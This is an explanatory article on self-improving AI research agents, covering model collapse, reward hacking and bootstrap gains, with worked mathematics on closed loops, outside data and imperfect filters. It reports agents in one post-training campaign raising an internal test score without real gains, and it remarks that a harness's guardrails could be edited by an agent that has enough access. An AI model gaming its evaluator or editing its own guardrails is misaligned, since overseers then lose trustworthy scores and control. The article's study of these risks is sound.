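# Collapse and bootstrap gains in self-improving AI research agents

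## What is a self-improving research loop, and what counts as collapse or gain?

A research agent is an AI system that proposes, codes, runs and interprets experiments with little human help. It usually combines a large language model (a neural network trained to continue text) with a harness (the code that controls the model's search, memory, tools and checks). If the experiments are about AI, their results can help build a better research agent, which can run the next experiments. This is the simplest form of recursive self-improvement, in which an improved system helps produce the next improvement. It often involves self-training, which means updating a model on text, code, answers or judgements that it or an earlier version produced.

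Ability can grow in such a process, but it can also decay, because a model that learns from its own output also learns from its own mistakes. Researchers have observed both, mostly in different experiments, and telling which result bears on which question requires some care with terms.

### Origins

The classic account of self-improvement comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good, who in the mid-1960s imagined a machine that could design a machine better than itself, which could then do the same. He called the result an intelligence explosion. In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber formalized the idea with the Gödel machine, a program that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite would be useful. The self-modifying agents built since then test their changes instead of proving them useful. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) describes one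 of them, the Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025, which keeps an archive of altered versions of itself and tests them on coding benchmarks.

The opposite worry is much more recent. In 2023, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues repeatedly trained generative models on the output of earlier ones and found that later generations lost the rarer parts of the original data. They called this model collapse. Others soon objected that the damage depends on how the training is set up, especially on whether researchers keep the original data.

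### One turn of the loop

The loop is ordinary trial and error. A system proposes a change, tests it, keeps or rejects it, and records the result to inform the next proposal. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) calls this "propose-measure-revise" and counts crashes and failed runs as part of the evidence, as a human researcher would.

In one example, Shi, He and colleagues at Amazon (2026, *A-Evolve-Training*) had agents take over the post-training of a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model from NVIDIA. Post-training is the stage after a model has learned from bulk text, when developers work on its reasoning and behaviour. The goal was a high score in a public logic-puzzle competition.

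Each round began with eight identical agents and one human-checked package of training code, data pipeline and base model. One agent reran the baseline, to show how much scores vary by chance. The other seven each took one thing to vary, such as the data mix or the training schedule, and rewrote the recipe. They then launched the training runs, debugged them and scored the resulting models on an internal test. A collector agent gathered the results and fetched the scores from the competition's public leaderboard. Finally a "meta agent" decided which settings would become standard and which belonged on a list of dead ends, and wrote the search policy for the next round. Shi and colleagues give these scores:

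| Round | Internal score | Leaderboard score | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 0.80 | Human-written baseline |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 | Better schedules and optimiser settings raised both scores |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 | Gains added up, but chance variation could now hide small ones |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 | Agents fitted one weak type of puzzle |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 | Agents rebalanced the puzzle types and stopped chasing the internal score |

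In round 3, the agents raised the internal test score on equation puzzles, which had long been stuck at about 0.65, to as high as 0.82, but the leaderboard score barely changed. When the agents gave those puzzles less weight, the internal score on them fell but the leaderboard score did not. The meta agent then changed the policy so that a higher internal score alone no longer counted as an improvement. The final score of 0.86 was one point below the best human entry and ranked eighth of roughly 4,000.

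This was a single campaign that nobody has repeated, and one-point steps are small when runs are noisy. The agents also read the leaderboard between rounds and used it to guide their next steps, so its score does not fit the term "held-out", which Shi and colleagues use for it. A held-out test plays no part in training or in choosing between candidates. The leaderboard was still an outside check, meaning a test whose scoring does not depend on the model being improved.

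*Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter test. Four agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 spent 104 hours post-training Qwen3-4B-Base, a small pretrained model. The agents could see the model's scores on six development tasks, which rose from 15.9 to 67.3 on average. Its score on a second suite, which the agents did not know existed, rose from 9.2 to 48.2. The Qwen vendor's own post-trained version scored 66.5 and 47.9, about the same as the agents' model.

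Even so, Zhou and colleagues rightly call this a weaker form of recursive self-improvement, because the agents trained a model that never took over their job. The Amazon case also lacks this step. In a full loop, the agent would design a training method, use it to train its successor, and hand the successor the next round of research.

### What a round can change

Errors in training data are the hardest to notice, and they carry over into every model trained on that data. The Athanor agents read samples of their data, caught problems with format, length and difficulty, and dropped 1,093 rows that no program could score. They rarely checked whether the answers were correct, and their planned filter for answers that looked like noise never ran.

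A change to the weights, the numbers that training adjusts, is hard to interpret but easy to undo if someone has kept the old copy. People can inspect a change to the harness line by line, since the harness consists of text and code, but it can be harder to undo. Chen and colleagues point out that harness changes accumulate and spread. For example, a faulty stored procedure in a shared library can reach many other agents. The harness may also contain the guardrails, in which case an agent with enough access can edit those too.

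The evaluator is the riskiest part of the loop to change, because every later decision to keep or reject depends on it. If a round loosens the test slightly, all later work will look a little better, and the problem won't be visible in any score inside the loop. But keeping the evaluator fixed forever can also fail, as in round 3 of the Amazon campaign, where a test that was a useful guide for the search at 0.82 was misleading at 0.93.

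Shi and colleagues dealt with this by keeping the starting package, the evaluation and the top-level rules fixed, and carrying only the search policy over from round to round. They had first tried specialised agents that built on one another's unfinished work, much as a human team does. That approach failed, and they blame unnoticed variation that accumulated along with the intended changes.

### Who decides that a change is an improvement?

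A change is an improvement only by some criterion, and loops differ most in where that criterion comes from. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) distinguishes three kinds.

- In a *closed* loop, the current model generates the examples and its successor learns mainly to reproduce them. A perfect copy is then the best possible result, so nothing in the objective points towards improvement.
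- In an *externally evaluated* loop, the model may still generate nearly everything, but a rule set, an environment, a proof checker or a measurement picks the winners. Chess self-play belongs here: the program produces all the games, and the rules decide who won.
- In a *mechanism-seeking* loop, the system builds an explicit hypothesis about how something works, derives consequences that were not in its data, and lets observation or formal checking decide between rival hypotheses. Good science works this way.

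We therefore cannot tell which kind of loop we have from the share of machine-made data. In chess self-play, all the data can be machine-made without harm. Chen and colleagues credit Zenil with the stronger claim that a loop must degenerate if its fraction of outside data shrinks towards zero. Zenil and colleagues now reject that formulation as too strong, because ever smaller corrections can still add up to enough to prevent degeneration.

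The open-ended case remains difficult. Chess has a fixed win condition, but a system meant to get better at research in general will sometimes have to decide what to measure and build the test itself. The evaluator then starts to come from the same source as the proposals.

Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026, nearly three quarters of them posted in 2026. They classify loops by who reviews the changes. Their scale runs from *human in the loop* (a person reviews each change), through *human on the loop* (the signal is automatic, but people audit results and control deployment), to *closed* (the system generates, validates and applies changes with no human review). They also classify loops by what improves: the system's behaviour in use, its trained weights, its evaluator, or the research process.

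One survey classifies by far the largest part of this literature as bounded self-refinement, meaning improvement against a fixed external evaluator. It reserves the term open-ended recursive self-improvement for systems that also change the criteria or machinery of improvement, and it finds very few of them. The survey covers only a sample of the literature, one person did the sorting, and work inside the leading companies is included only where they have published it.

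"Closed" thus has two meanings, because removing people from the loop and removing the outside check are separate decisions. The Amazon campaign ran with no human between setup and submission, so it was at or near the closed end of the survey's scale. It was not closed in the sense of Zenil and colleagues, because the agents kept receiving results from a leaderboard they could not alter. A loop could also include a person who approves whatever the model's own summary recommends, but it is hard to see what protection that would give.

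### Gains, single and compounding

Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, count a process as self-improvement only if it runs without continuous human supervision and continues over repeated rounds, with later rounds reusing the products of earlier ones. This excludes one-off refinement but allows help from a stronger teacher model. *Bootstrap gain* is a narrower term for an increase in ability that a system obtains from its own output, without a stronger teacher.

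By that standard, much of the Athanor result does not count as a bootstrap gain, because learning from material written by stronger models is closer to being taught. The agents could not call a teacher model during the campaign, but they were far more capable than the small model they were training. Stronger models had also written much of the public data the agents used, and between 76 and 87 per cent of the public data in each agent's first mixture came from one corpus of reasoning traces.

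Later stages come closer to a self-improving loop. One agent had its fine-tuned model attempt problems, then trained it with reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of answers that earn a reward, in this case one set by fixed rules. With this training, a change to how answers were sampled, and a rebuilt set of problems, the development score rose from 49.7 to 57.3. In the last stage, models trained on their own shortest correct answers, and the team's best score rose from 65.5 to 66.1. This gain of 0.6 is smaller than the standard error of 0.8 reported for the final score.

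A gain can be real without compounding. As Zenil and colleagues stress, Good's argument requires better capability to improve the process that produces further capability. The Amazon campaign restarted from the same base model every round, so a winning model passed on only lessons in the search policy. Its leaderboard gains of 0.02, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01 don't look like an intelligence explosion, though four rounds just under the best human score could hardly have shown one. In Athanor, each stage started from earlier models, so gains accumulated in the weights, but the same Opus 5.5 agents did the research throughout.

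Chen and colleagues regard AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind coding agent, as the clearest existing example of AI output feeding back into AI development. It found faster matrix-multiplication code and better data-centre scheduling, and Google used both. More efficient computation helps with the next model, but Good's argument depends on whether it also makes further discoveries come faster.

### Collapse, and what resembles it

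*Self-training collapse* covers any lasting loss of diversity, correctness or ability caused by a system learning from its own output.

*Model collapse* happens when a model trains on generated data, usually over several generations, and it can happen without any reward. The model loses rare cases first, because a finite sample tends to miss them. Meanwhile, average performance may look fine or even improve. Later the model drifts away from the original distribution, no longer distinguishes things it once did, and produces much the same output whatever the input.

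*Policy collapse* happens within a single reinforcement learning run. A policy is the model's tendency to give one answer rather than another. Suppose there is no answer key, so the training program samples three answers to each problem and rewards those that agree with the majority. This is a *self-graded reward*, a training signal computed from the model's own answers. If two answers are 12 and one is 15, the model becomes more likely to answer 12, even if 15 is correct. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) describes an end state in which the reward reaches its maximum, because the sampled answers all agree, while accuracy falls, often until the model gives the same answer to every problem.

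Narrowing is easy to miss because it does not always hurt at first. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) reports that, in experiments with majority-vote rewards, a bonus for rare answers raised the chance that at least one of 32 samples was correct but lowered the chance that a single sample was correct. Judged only on single-sample accuracy, the narrower policy trained without the bonus would have looked better.

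*Reward hacking* means raising the measured score without achieving what the score was meant to measure, whether or not this is intended. Round 3 of the Amazon campaign fits this definition because the internal score rose by nine points while the leaderboard score rose by only one. It was not a collapse, because nothing was lost. Policy collapse under a majority-vote reward is both reward hacking and collapse, since the score rises for the wrong reason and an ability disappears.

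A *plateau* is the mildest case, in which progress stops but the system keeps what it has. Athanor was approaching one. Its score passed about 60 after $2,400 of spending, and the last six points cost about $8,000 more. Zhou and colleagues attribute much of the limit to a lack of variety. The four copies of one agent all built on the same public collection of reasoning traces within the first hour, converged early on one recipe and tested few alternatives. An observer with only the loop's own score could tell a plateau from a gain, but might well mistake policy collapse for success.

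### Cheap proposals and expensive checks

Zenil and colleagues note that generative models have made candidate programs, proofs and training recipes extremely cheap to produce, so the bottleneck is now finding out which ones are good. Athanor's accounts support this. The agents' inference cost $1,074, while the GPU time to carry out and evaluate their ideas cost about $10,800. The agents spent 87 per cent of the time waiting for jobs to finish.

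It is therefore tempting to cut back on the checks. A model can write its own training examples, grade them, and predict which experiments would have worked, all with little compute. This is sometimes sound, and it is why people expect self-improvement to be fast. But a mistaken model produces mistaken examples just as easily, and will tend to give them high grades.

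## Why can training on a model's own output destroy information?

The simplest case is a closed loop, in which a model trains on its own output without any reward, filter or new data. Zenil (2026), in *On Solomonoff Induction in Large Language Models and the Limits of Self-Improving*, finds that perfect copying in such a loop would neither improve nor harm the model, but small copying errors do harm because nothing corrects them.

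### Perfect copying

Write Q for the model's distribution, meaning the probability it gives to each possible output, and R for the successor's. Language models usually train by minimising cross-entropy, which is the average of −log R(x) over the training examples x. This loss is high when the successor gives a low probability to something that does occur in the data. If all the examples come from Q, the expected loss splits into two parts:

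expected loss = H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

H(Q), the entropy of Q, measures how varied the old model's output is, and the successor cannot change it. D(Q‖R), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far R is from Q. It is never negative and is zero only when R = Q, so the best possible successor is an exact copy of the old model.

Suppose the model answers a certain question correctly 60 per cent of the time. A successor that learned to match the model's output perfectly would do the same, and so would every later one. The loss doesn't measure whether an answer is true, so a successor that was right 70 per cent of the time would have a higher loss. More computing power would only bring the successor closer to 60 per cent.

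The data-processing inequality, a general theorem, implies that a model that learns only from its predecessor's output cannot contain more information about the outside world than the predecessor did. The theorem does not require any information to be lost, and exact copying preserves all of it.

Zenil also tested a small closed loop using 48 hidden rules, each of which generated a string of bits. A program guessed each rule from the first eight bits, then revised its guess in each of 14 rounds after receiving one more bit as evidence. When the new bit came from the program's own current guess, its accuracy at predicting later bits ended at 0.538, little better than a coin toss and about where it had started. Its guesses agreed perfectly with the evidence, but it had generated the new evidence itself. When it instead received one true bit per round, at a random position, its accuracy rose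 to 0.990. The program searched a list of simple rules and was nothing like a language model, but its closed loop is a clear example of a learner gaining nothing from its own output.

### Copying from a finite sample

Real training uses a finite sample, which almost never matches its source exactly. Suppose the old model generates N examples, and the new model uses the frequencies in those examples as its probabilities. Zenil measures variety as the chance that two independent outputs differ, V = 1 − Σq², where the sum runs over the probabilities q of all possible outputs. V is 1 − 10 × 0.1² = 0.90 for ten equally likely outputs and 0 when only one output is possible.

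Let q′ be the frequency of one output in the sample. Its expected value is q, so no output has a tendency to rise or fall. But q′ varies by chance, with variance q(1 − q)/N. Since the average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, the expected value of q′² is q² + q(1 − q)/N. Adding this up over all outputs gives

expected V after one round = (1 − 1/N) × V

With N = 100, each round removes on average 1 per cent of the remaining variety, V. A model with ten equally likely outputs starts at V = 0.90, and its expected V after 100 rounds is 0.90 × 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.33. If N stays fixed, V tends to zero, and the model eventually gives the same output every time.

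Chance decides which output ends up as the only one left. Xie and Hu (2026) state in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* that, in a loop without real data, each output's probability of being the one left equals its initial share. A model that was initially right 60 per cent of the time would end up always right in 60 per cent of such loops and always wrong in the other 40 per cent. The average accuracy over many loops would not change, though every loop would have lost the alternative answer.

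Rare outputs usually disappear first. An output with probability 0.01 is missing from a sample of 100 with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. The new model then gives it zero probability, so it cannot appear in any later sample from the loop. The chance that it has disappeared is about 0.53 after two rounds and about 0.84 after ten. Over those ten rounds V falls by less than a tenth, so a measure of overall variety can stay high even when most of the rare outputs are gone.

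Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, calculated how fast information is lost for some standard distributions. The number of rounds before a word is forgotten is roughly proportional to how often it appeared in the original corpus, so a word with ten occurrences lasts about ten times as long as a word with one. When each round re-estimates a bell curve from n samples, the curve's spread shrinks to zero after roughly n rounds.

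Larger samples slow the loss, but no fixed sample size stops it. The sample size N has to keep growing fast enough for the sum of 1/N over all rounds to stay finite. If N started at 100 and doubled every round, the loop would lose only about 2 per cent of its variety in total.

Using several models slows the loss of variety in much the same way. Suppose ten models each train on 100 examples from their pooled output. Together they draw 1,000 examples, so each round multiplies the pool's variety by 1 − 1/1,000, and after 100 rounds V is about 0.81 instead of 0.33. Zenil similarly argues that groups of models may lose diversity more slowly but reinforce the errors they share.

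Training a neural network introduces errors that counting frequencies does not. Xie and Hu name two besides the error from a finite sample: the network may be unable to represent the true distribution, and training may fail to find the best fit that the network could represent. More data does not remove either error.

Developers often sample from a model at a lowered temperature, which can also narrow its output directly by making likely outputs even more likely. Xie and Hu warn that low temperatures prune rare events from the next training set. Suppose a model gives one answer 60 per cent of the time and another 40 per cent, and each round's data is sampled at temperature 0.8. Even with unlimited samples and perfect copying, the first answer's share would rise to about 98 per cent in ten rounds. This is worse than random drift in one respect, because it always favours the answer that starts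 ahead.

### How much outside data is enough?

Now let a share α of each round's training data come from the true distribution P, and the rest from the current model. With exact copying, the successor reproduces this mixture, so its error is

Q(next) − P = (1 − α)(Q − P)

If the share α is 10 per cent, each round removes a tenth of the remaining error. The fraction of the initial error left after several rounds is the product of the factors (1 − α) for those rounds.

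α does not have to stay above a minimum value. In both of the schedules compared below, it shrinks towards zero, with rounds counted from t = 0.

- With α = 1/(t+2), the shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The factors are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, and when we multiply them, each numerator cancels the denominator before it. After t rounds, 1/(t+1) of the error is left. That is 1 per cent after 99 rounds, and it goes to zero.
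- With α = 1/(t+2)², the shares are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The product of the factors 3/4, 8/9, 15/16 and so on is (t+2)/(2(t+1)), which never falls below one half. Half of the initial error stays for good.

The two cases differ in the sum of the shares. The first series, 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, grows without limit, while the second adds up to only about 0.645. Each round multiplies the remaining error by 1 − α, so the logarithm of the error changes by log(1 − α), which is close to −α for small α. The error therefore goes to zero if the shares add up to infinity, but some of it remains if their sum is finite, unless one round uses only outside data.

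The analysis so far assumes exact copying. With finite samples, each round loses more information, which the outside data must also offset. If α is constant, the loss and the offset reach a balance. For N = 100 and ten equally likely outputs, Zenil's equations imply that an outside share of 10 per cent keeps V at about 0.85 on average. Even 1 per cent, or one outside example per round, keeps it at about 0.60. Outside examples can also bring back an output that the model has lost.

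If α shrinks towards zero, the sample has to grow. Zenil proves that the error disappears if the shares sum to infinity and the number of outside examples per round, N × α, grows without limit. His example combines the share 1/(t+2) with a sample of (t+2)² examples. When the share reaches 1 per cent, the sample has 10,000 examples, about 100 of them from outside. At 0.1 per cent, it has a million, about 1,000 of them from outside. If N stayed at 100 with the same shares, the loop would receive less than one outside example per round after about a hundred rounds, and V would tend to zero.

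### The classic experiments

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), the best-known demonstration in real models, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues started with OPT-125m, a small language model with 125 million parameters. According to DailyAI's *AI models face collapse when trained on AI-generated data, study finds* (2024), they fine-tuned it on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and used the text it generated to train the next model. They found the same kind of decay in two simpler families of generative models, Gaussian mixtures and variational autoencoders.

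Popular Science's *AI trained on AI churns out gibberish garbage* reports that the language experiment ran for nine generations after the first. The researchers gave the models a passage about church architecture to continue, and the continuations got worse from generation to generation. The last model repeated a phrase about jackrabbits. Shumailov told Gizmodo that complete breakdown comes only at a late stage, after the loss of variance, the same order as in the finite-sample calculation. That calculation would not by itself produce gibberish, because a model that only copies frequencies can never output anything that was not in its data. So some of the later breakdown must come from the other errors that neural networks add.

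The theory in this work also rests on particular assumptions about the training data. In *Author Correction*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2025) later corrected the sentence stating the assumption behind their mathematical models.

Sina Alemohammad and colleagues studied similar loops in 2023 and called them "self-consuming". According to *Anchored or Drifting* (2026), they found that quality or diversity declines step by step when each generation receives too little fresh real data. They named this Model Autophagy Disorder, after the process in which a cell digests parts of itself. Popular accounts tend to omit that the decline depends on how much fresh data comes in. A loop can also lose variety while keeping up the quality of typical outputs, as in the low-temperature example.

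### Replacing data or accumulating it

In the closed loops described so far, each round's output replaces the previous round's data. But developers can keep their old data, and they have no obvious reason not to. According to the summary in *Technohybridism* (2026), Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues report in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that collapse is avoidable when generated data accumulates alongside the real data.

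The frequency-copying model shows why this works. The pool starts with 100 real examples, ten of each output. In every round, the model fits the whole pool, generates 100 new examples and adds them to the pool. The first new batch makes up half of the pool when it is added, the second a third, and the third a quarter. Each batch still contains sampling errors, but they have less and less effect on the pool. In round t, counting from 0, the expected V of the pool shrinks by a factor of 1 − 1/(100(t+2)²), and the total loss is about 0.6 per cent, however many rounds follow.

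The table compares the loops discussed so far. All of them start with ten equally likely outputs and V = 0.90.

| Training data in each round | Expected V in the long run |
|---|---|
| 100 examples, all from the latest model | 0 (0.33 after 100 rounds) |
| 100 examples, 1 per cent from outside | about 0.60 |
| 100 examples, 10 per cent from outside | about 0.85 |
| 100 examples, outside share 1/(t+2) | 0 |
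| (t+2)² examples, outside share 1/(t+2) | 0.90 |
| All earlier data plus 100 new examples from the model | about 0.89 |

These figures hold for a model that only counts and are not forecasts for a language model. They do show that the same learner can collapse or remain stable depending on how its developers handle the data. In the last row, almost nothing has been lost after 100 rounds, even though the original examples make up less than 1 per cent of the pool.

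However, accumulation only keeps the expected frequencies in the pool the same as those in the original sample. This includes any errors in that sample, and an output missing from it never appears. Fresh outside data can correct such errors.

Other research seems to contradict the optimistic result. Xie and Hu report that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse, and that larger models are more prone to amplify it. Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues make the best-known case that a small proportion is harmful in *Strong Model Collapse*.

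This kind of harm doesn't require a loop. Suppose that 1 per cent of a training set comes from a flawed model and the rest is real. However large the set grows in these proportions, the best fit is the mixture, which contains 1 per cent of the flawed model's error. The error therefore stops shrinking at a floor, whereas with real data alone it would keep shrinking as the set grew. In a small training run, much larger errors would hide the floor, but in a very large run it could be the main limit on the model. A larger model may suffer more because it fits everything in the data more closely, including the flaws.

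The two results are compatible because they address different questions. Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask whether damage keeps building up over the rounds, while Dohmatob and colleagues ask whether a model does worse than it would with real data only. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025), by Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues, argues more generally that researchers use conflicting definitions of model collapse. For example, the loop in the second row of the table, which settles at V = 0.60, has collapsed if the term means doing clearly worse than with real data, but not if it means that variety goes to zero.

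Whether a developer should add synthetic data depends on how much real data is available, and neither definition of collapse settles the choice. If there is plenty of real data, adding flawed synthetic data could do lasting harm. But a developer who has run out of real data would otherwise have to train on a smaller set, and the mixture might well be better even though it has an error floor.

### What Zenil claims and withdraws

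Zenil argued for the stronger claim that a loop must collapse if its share of outside data tends to zero. In his account, outside data pulls the model's average back towards the true average. As the share shrinks, this pull weakens, sampling errors add up, and the model's average drifts away from the true one. He concluded that an AI system needs a permanent minimum share of outside data, and that self-training would lead to an "implosion" of diversity rather than the intelligence explosion others expected.

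This is largely right for samples of a fixed size, as the fourth row of the table shows. It fails when the samples grow fast enough, and Zenil now offers the schedule in the fifth row as a counterexample. He also corrects the idea that methods that favour short explanations can escape the data-processing inequality. They may find structure in the data that other methods miss, but they cannot create information about the world.

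He no longer claims that every self-training system collapses, only that imitation alone gives no direction of improvement. He says a system would count against his wider thesis if it only matched distributions, had no independent evaluation or equivalent, and still kept improving on outside tests across changing fields.

Hackaday's *Why Model Collapse In LLMs Is Inevitable With Self-Learning* draws two conclusions from Zenil's paper that the mathematics does not support: that a language model degenerates whenever its outside input falls, and that models therefore need a constant supply of human-generated data. In the table, a loop with only 10 per cent outside data keeps most of its variety indefinitely. The outside input also does not have to come from people, since Zenil counts experiments, measurements and proof checkers as well.

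Collapse is irreversible when a model trains only on its own output, because an output with probability zero can never return. The abstract of *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* attributes "irreversible defects" to the indiscriminate use of generated content, and Xie and Hu consider recovery from collapse nearly impossible. Both claims hold under that condition, but a developer who has kept the original data can train on it again. A research agent working on new problems may have no original data to return to, and then it needs some other way to find out which of its outputs are wrong.

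## How can a model learn more than it knew from its own output?

Suppose again that a model answers a question correctly 60 per cent of the time. It writes 100 answers, and an outside check removes the 40 wrong ones. A new model that copies the remaining 60 will be right every time, even though the first model wrote all of its training data. Developers can then repeat the procedure with the better model.

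On a single question this is only memorization. A bootstrap gain requires improvement on new questions, which can happen when the surviving answers use methods that also work on those questions.

### From self-play to verified rewards

The most famous case is AlphaZero, a game-playing program that DeepMind presented in 2017. It started with the rules of the game and a neural network with random weights, and it used no human games. For every move, it used the network to guide a search through possible continuations, which usually found a better move than the network alone would have picked. AlphaZero then trained the network to predict the search's choice and the eventual winner, and the better network made the next search stronger. The rules determined which positions the search could reach and who had won.

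In 2022 Eric Zelikman and colleagues applied a similar idea to language models with STaR, the Self-Taught Reasoner. The model wrote out its reasoning on questions with known answers, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the reasoning that ended in the right answer. When the model failed, they gave it the answer as a hint and had it try to write reasoning that led there, so that hard questions also contributed training data. They checked only the final answer, so faulty reasoning that reached the right answer also entered the training data.

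Recent systems mostly use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A program checks the model's final answer against a key, or runs its code against tests, and returns a reward of 1 or 0. A common method samples a group of answers to each problem and compares their rewards, so a problem provides no training signal if all the answers fail or all succeed. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen et al., 2026) therefore sampled 16 answers per problem and kept only problems with between 1 and 15 correct answers. The smaller models never solved the study's graph puzzles in 16 tries, so larger models had to be used. Even a model that solves a problem 2 per cent of the time has a 72 per cent chance of failing all 16 tries.

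### What the check adds

The data-processing inequality limits what a successor can learn from its predecessor's output alone. Checking that output makes the training data depend on the verdicts too, so the limit no longer applies in that form. A pass-or-fail verdict carries at most one bit of information. If the model is right 20 per cent of the time, the average verdict carries 0.72 bits. If it is right 2 per cent of the time, the average is only 0.14 bits, because failure was almost certain before the check.

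Different checks provide different kinds of information. A measurement can reveal a fact about the world that the model could not have worked out by thinking, and an answer key passes on what the people who wrote it knew. A proof checker, by contrast, contains only axioms and rules of inference, which the model may have seen many times in training. Its verdict follows logically from them, so with unlimited computing power the model could have worked it out for itself.

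Zenil and colleagues argue that the conservation laws of information theory set a ceiling on a model's progress, but that the progress of a real model, with limited computing power, also depends on which information it can access. Running a program takes few resources and reliably gives a result that a language model would often predict wrongly. The result also doesn't depend on how confident the model was. Zenil and colleagues regard the essential requirement as keeping some channel that can show the system's current model to be wrong.

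A check of this kind covers only the property it tests. For example, a proof checker can establish that a proof is valid, but not that the theorem was worth proving.

### How good does the filter have to be?

Most checks make some mistakes. Suppose a filter accepts 95 per cent of correct answers and 5 per cent of wrong ones. If the model solves 20 per cent of its problems, 10,000 attempts contain 2,000 correct answers, of which the filter keeps 1,900. It also keeps 400 of the 8,000 wrong ones, so about 83 per cent of the kept data is correct. The same filter does much worse on harder problems:

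| Solve rate | Correct answers kept, per 10,000 attempts | Wrong answers kept | Share of kept data that is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,750 | 250 | 95% |
| 20% | 1,900 | 400 | 83% |
| 5% | 475 | 475 | 50% |
| 2% | 190 | 490 | 28% |
| 1% | 95 | 495 | 16% |

The filter multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 0.95/0.05, or 19, at every level of difficulty. At a solve rate of 2 per cent, the odds start at 1 to 49, so correct answers are still a minority after filtering. To bring the share of accepted answers that are correct back to 83 per cent, the filter could accept only about 0.4 per cent of wrong answers. A second filter as good as the original would raise the share to 88 per cent, but only if the two filters made their mistakes independently.

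Data that is 28 per cent correct is far better than the model's own 2 per cent, so one round of training on it should help. The effect of further rounds depends on the filter's mistakes. If they are random, a second round multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 19 again and brings the share of correct answers to 88 per cent. If the filter instead always accepts the same sort of wrong answer, such as code that fails only on an input nobody tested, every wrong answer left after the first round is of that sort. The second round then removes none of them, and the share stays at 28 per cent. If the model had started at 20 per cent, the share would have stopped rising at 83 per cent. Real filters are probably closer to this second case, because their mistakes usually have causes.

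Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, worked out when such errors ruin training altogether. Their theorem covers a simple classifier with two possible labels and unlimited generated data. Let p be the share of generated labels that are wrong, φ the chance that the filter keeps a correct label, and ψ the chance that it keeps a wrong one. The breakdown point is

p* = 1/(1 + ψ/φ)

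The trained classifier is always right when p is below p* and always wrong when p is above it. At this breakdown point, the wrong labels that pass the filter begin to outnumber the correct ones. For the filter in the table, p* is 0.95, which is the row with a 5 per cent solve rate. The switch is abrupt because there are only two labels. When a question has many possible answers, the wrong ones may be scattered, so the correct answer can be the most common even if it makes up less than half of the data.

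Feng and colleagues also tested the idea on a transformer (the type of neural network behind language models) that predicted the eigenvalues of small matrices, a standard calculation in linear algebra. Its single best guess was within 1 per cent of the truth on about 20 per cent of matrices. They used it to generate up to 10 million answers, 50 times the size of its original training set, and trained new models on them from scratch. The new model was worse than the old one when the answers were unfiltered, but accuracy nearly doubled with a perfect filter.

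They then tried filters that kept every correct answer and a fixed fraction of the wrong ones. The new model overtook the old one at a p* of about 0.65, when the filter still let through roughly half of the wrong answers. The theory predicts the switch when p* equals the old model's error rate, which was about 0.8. Feng and colleagues call the two values close, but the match is rough, and the theory was too pessimistic.

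A second experiment used news summaries from a Llama-2 model. Feng and colleagues selected the one-eighth of its summaries that best matched human-written ones, and a model trained on those did better than one trained on the full set of human summaries. Selection by Llama-3, which writes better summaries than Llama-2, worked about as well as choosing at random. Llama-2's own selection worked better, possibly because it favoured examples that were easy to learn. That selection also drew on articles that were not in the generator's training data, so this was not a closed loop.

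### The generation–verification gap

Where no outside check exists, a model can try to judge its own answers. This could work if recognizing a good answer is easier than producing one. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this intuition into a quantity that they could measure. Let J(f) be the average true score of model f on a task, such as its accuracy. A verifier g scores the model's answers, and the answers are then filtered or reweighted by those scores. The generation–verification gap is

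gap(f, g) = J(f after filtering by g) − J(f)

In the filter example, the gap is about 63 points at a solve rate of 20 per cent and 26 points at 2 per cent. In self-improvement, f and g are the same model. Song and colleagues show that the next model gains at least the gap, minus any accuracy lost when training fails to reproduce the filtered answers exactly. The model's answers must also vary in quality, since a filter cannot improve on 100 identical answers.

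They measured the gap in base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families by having each model generate 128 answers to each problem and grade each answer once. On grade-school maths problems, a Qwen-1.5 model with 7 billion parameters had an accuracy of 53 per cent and a gap of up to 7 points, depending on the grading method. The smallest Qwen-1.5 model had almost no gap. With some grading methods, the relative gap, which is the gap divided by the remaining room for improvement, grew steadily with pretraining compute.

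On factual questions the gap was close to zero even for large models, because a model that never learned a date can hardly recognize it among its guesses. Completed grids for small sudoku puzzles are easy to check in principle, but only a few of the largest models showed a clear gap on them. For one of these models, Qwen-2 with 72 billion parameters, self-filtering raised accuracy from 9 to 26 per cent. So the theoretical difficulty of checking does not reliably predict whether a particular model can do it.

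The gains did not last. On the maths problems, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, about as quickly for larger models as for smaller ones. The chance that at least one of a few answers was correct rose, but the chance that at least one of many was correct fell. The models had become more reliable but had lost some of the correct answers they used to produce only rarely.

When Song and colleagues filtered with the true answers instead, this loss of diversity disappeared. It remained when a 72-billion-parameter model graded the 7-billion-parameter model's answers, because on some questions the smaller model converged on wrong answers that the larger one accepted. The loop with consistent filter errors stalls in the same way.

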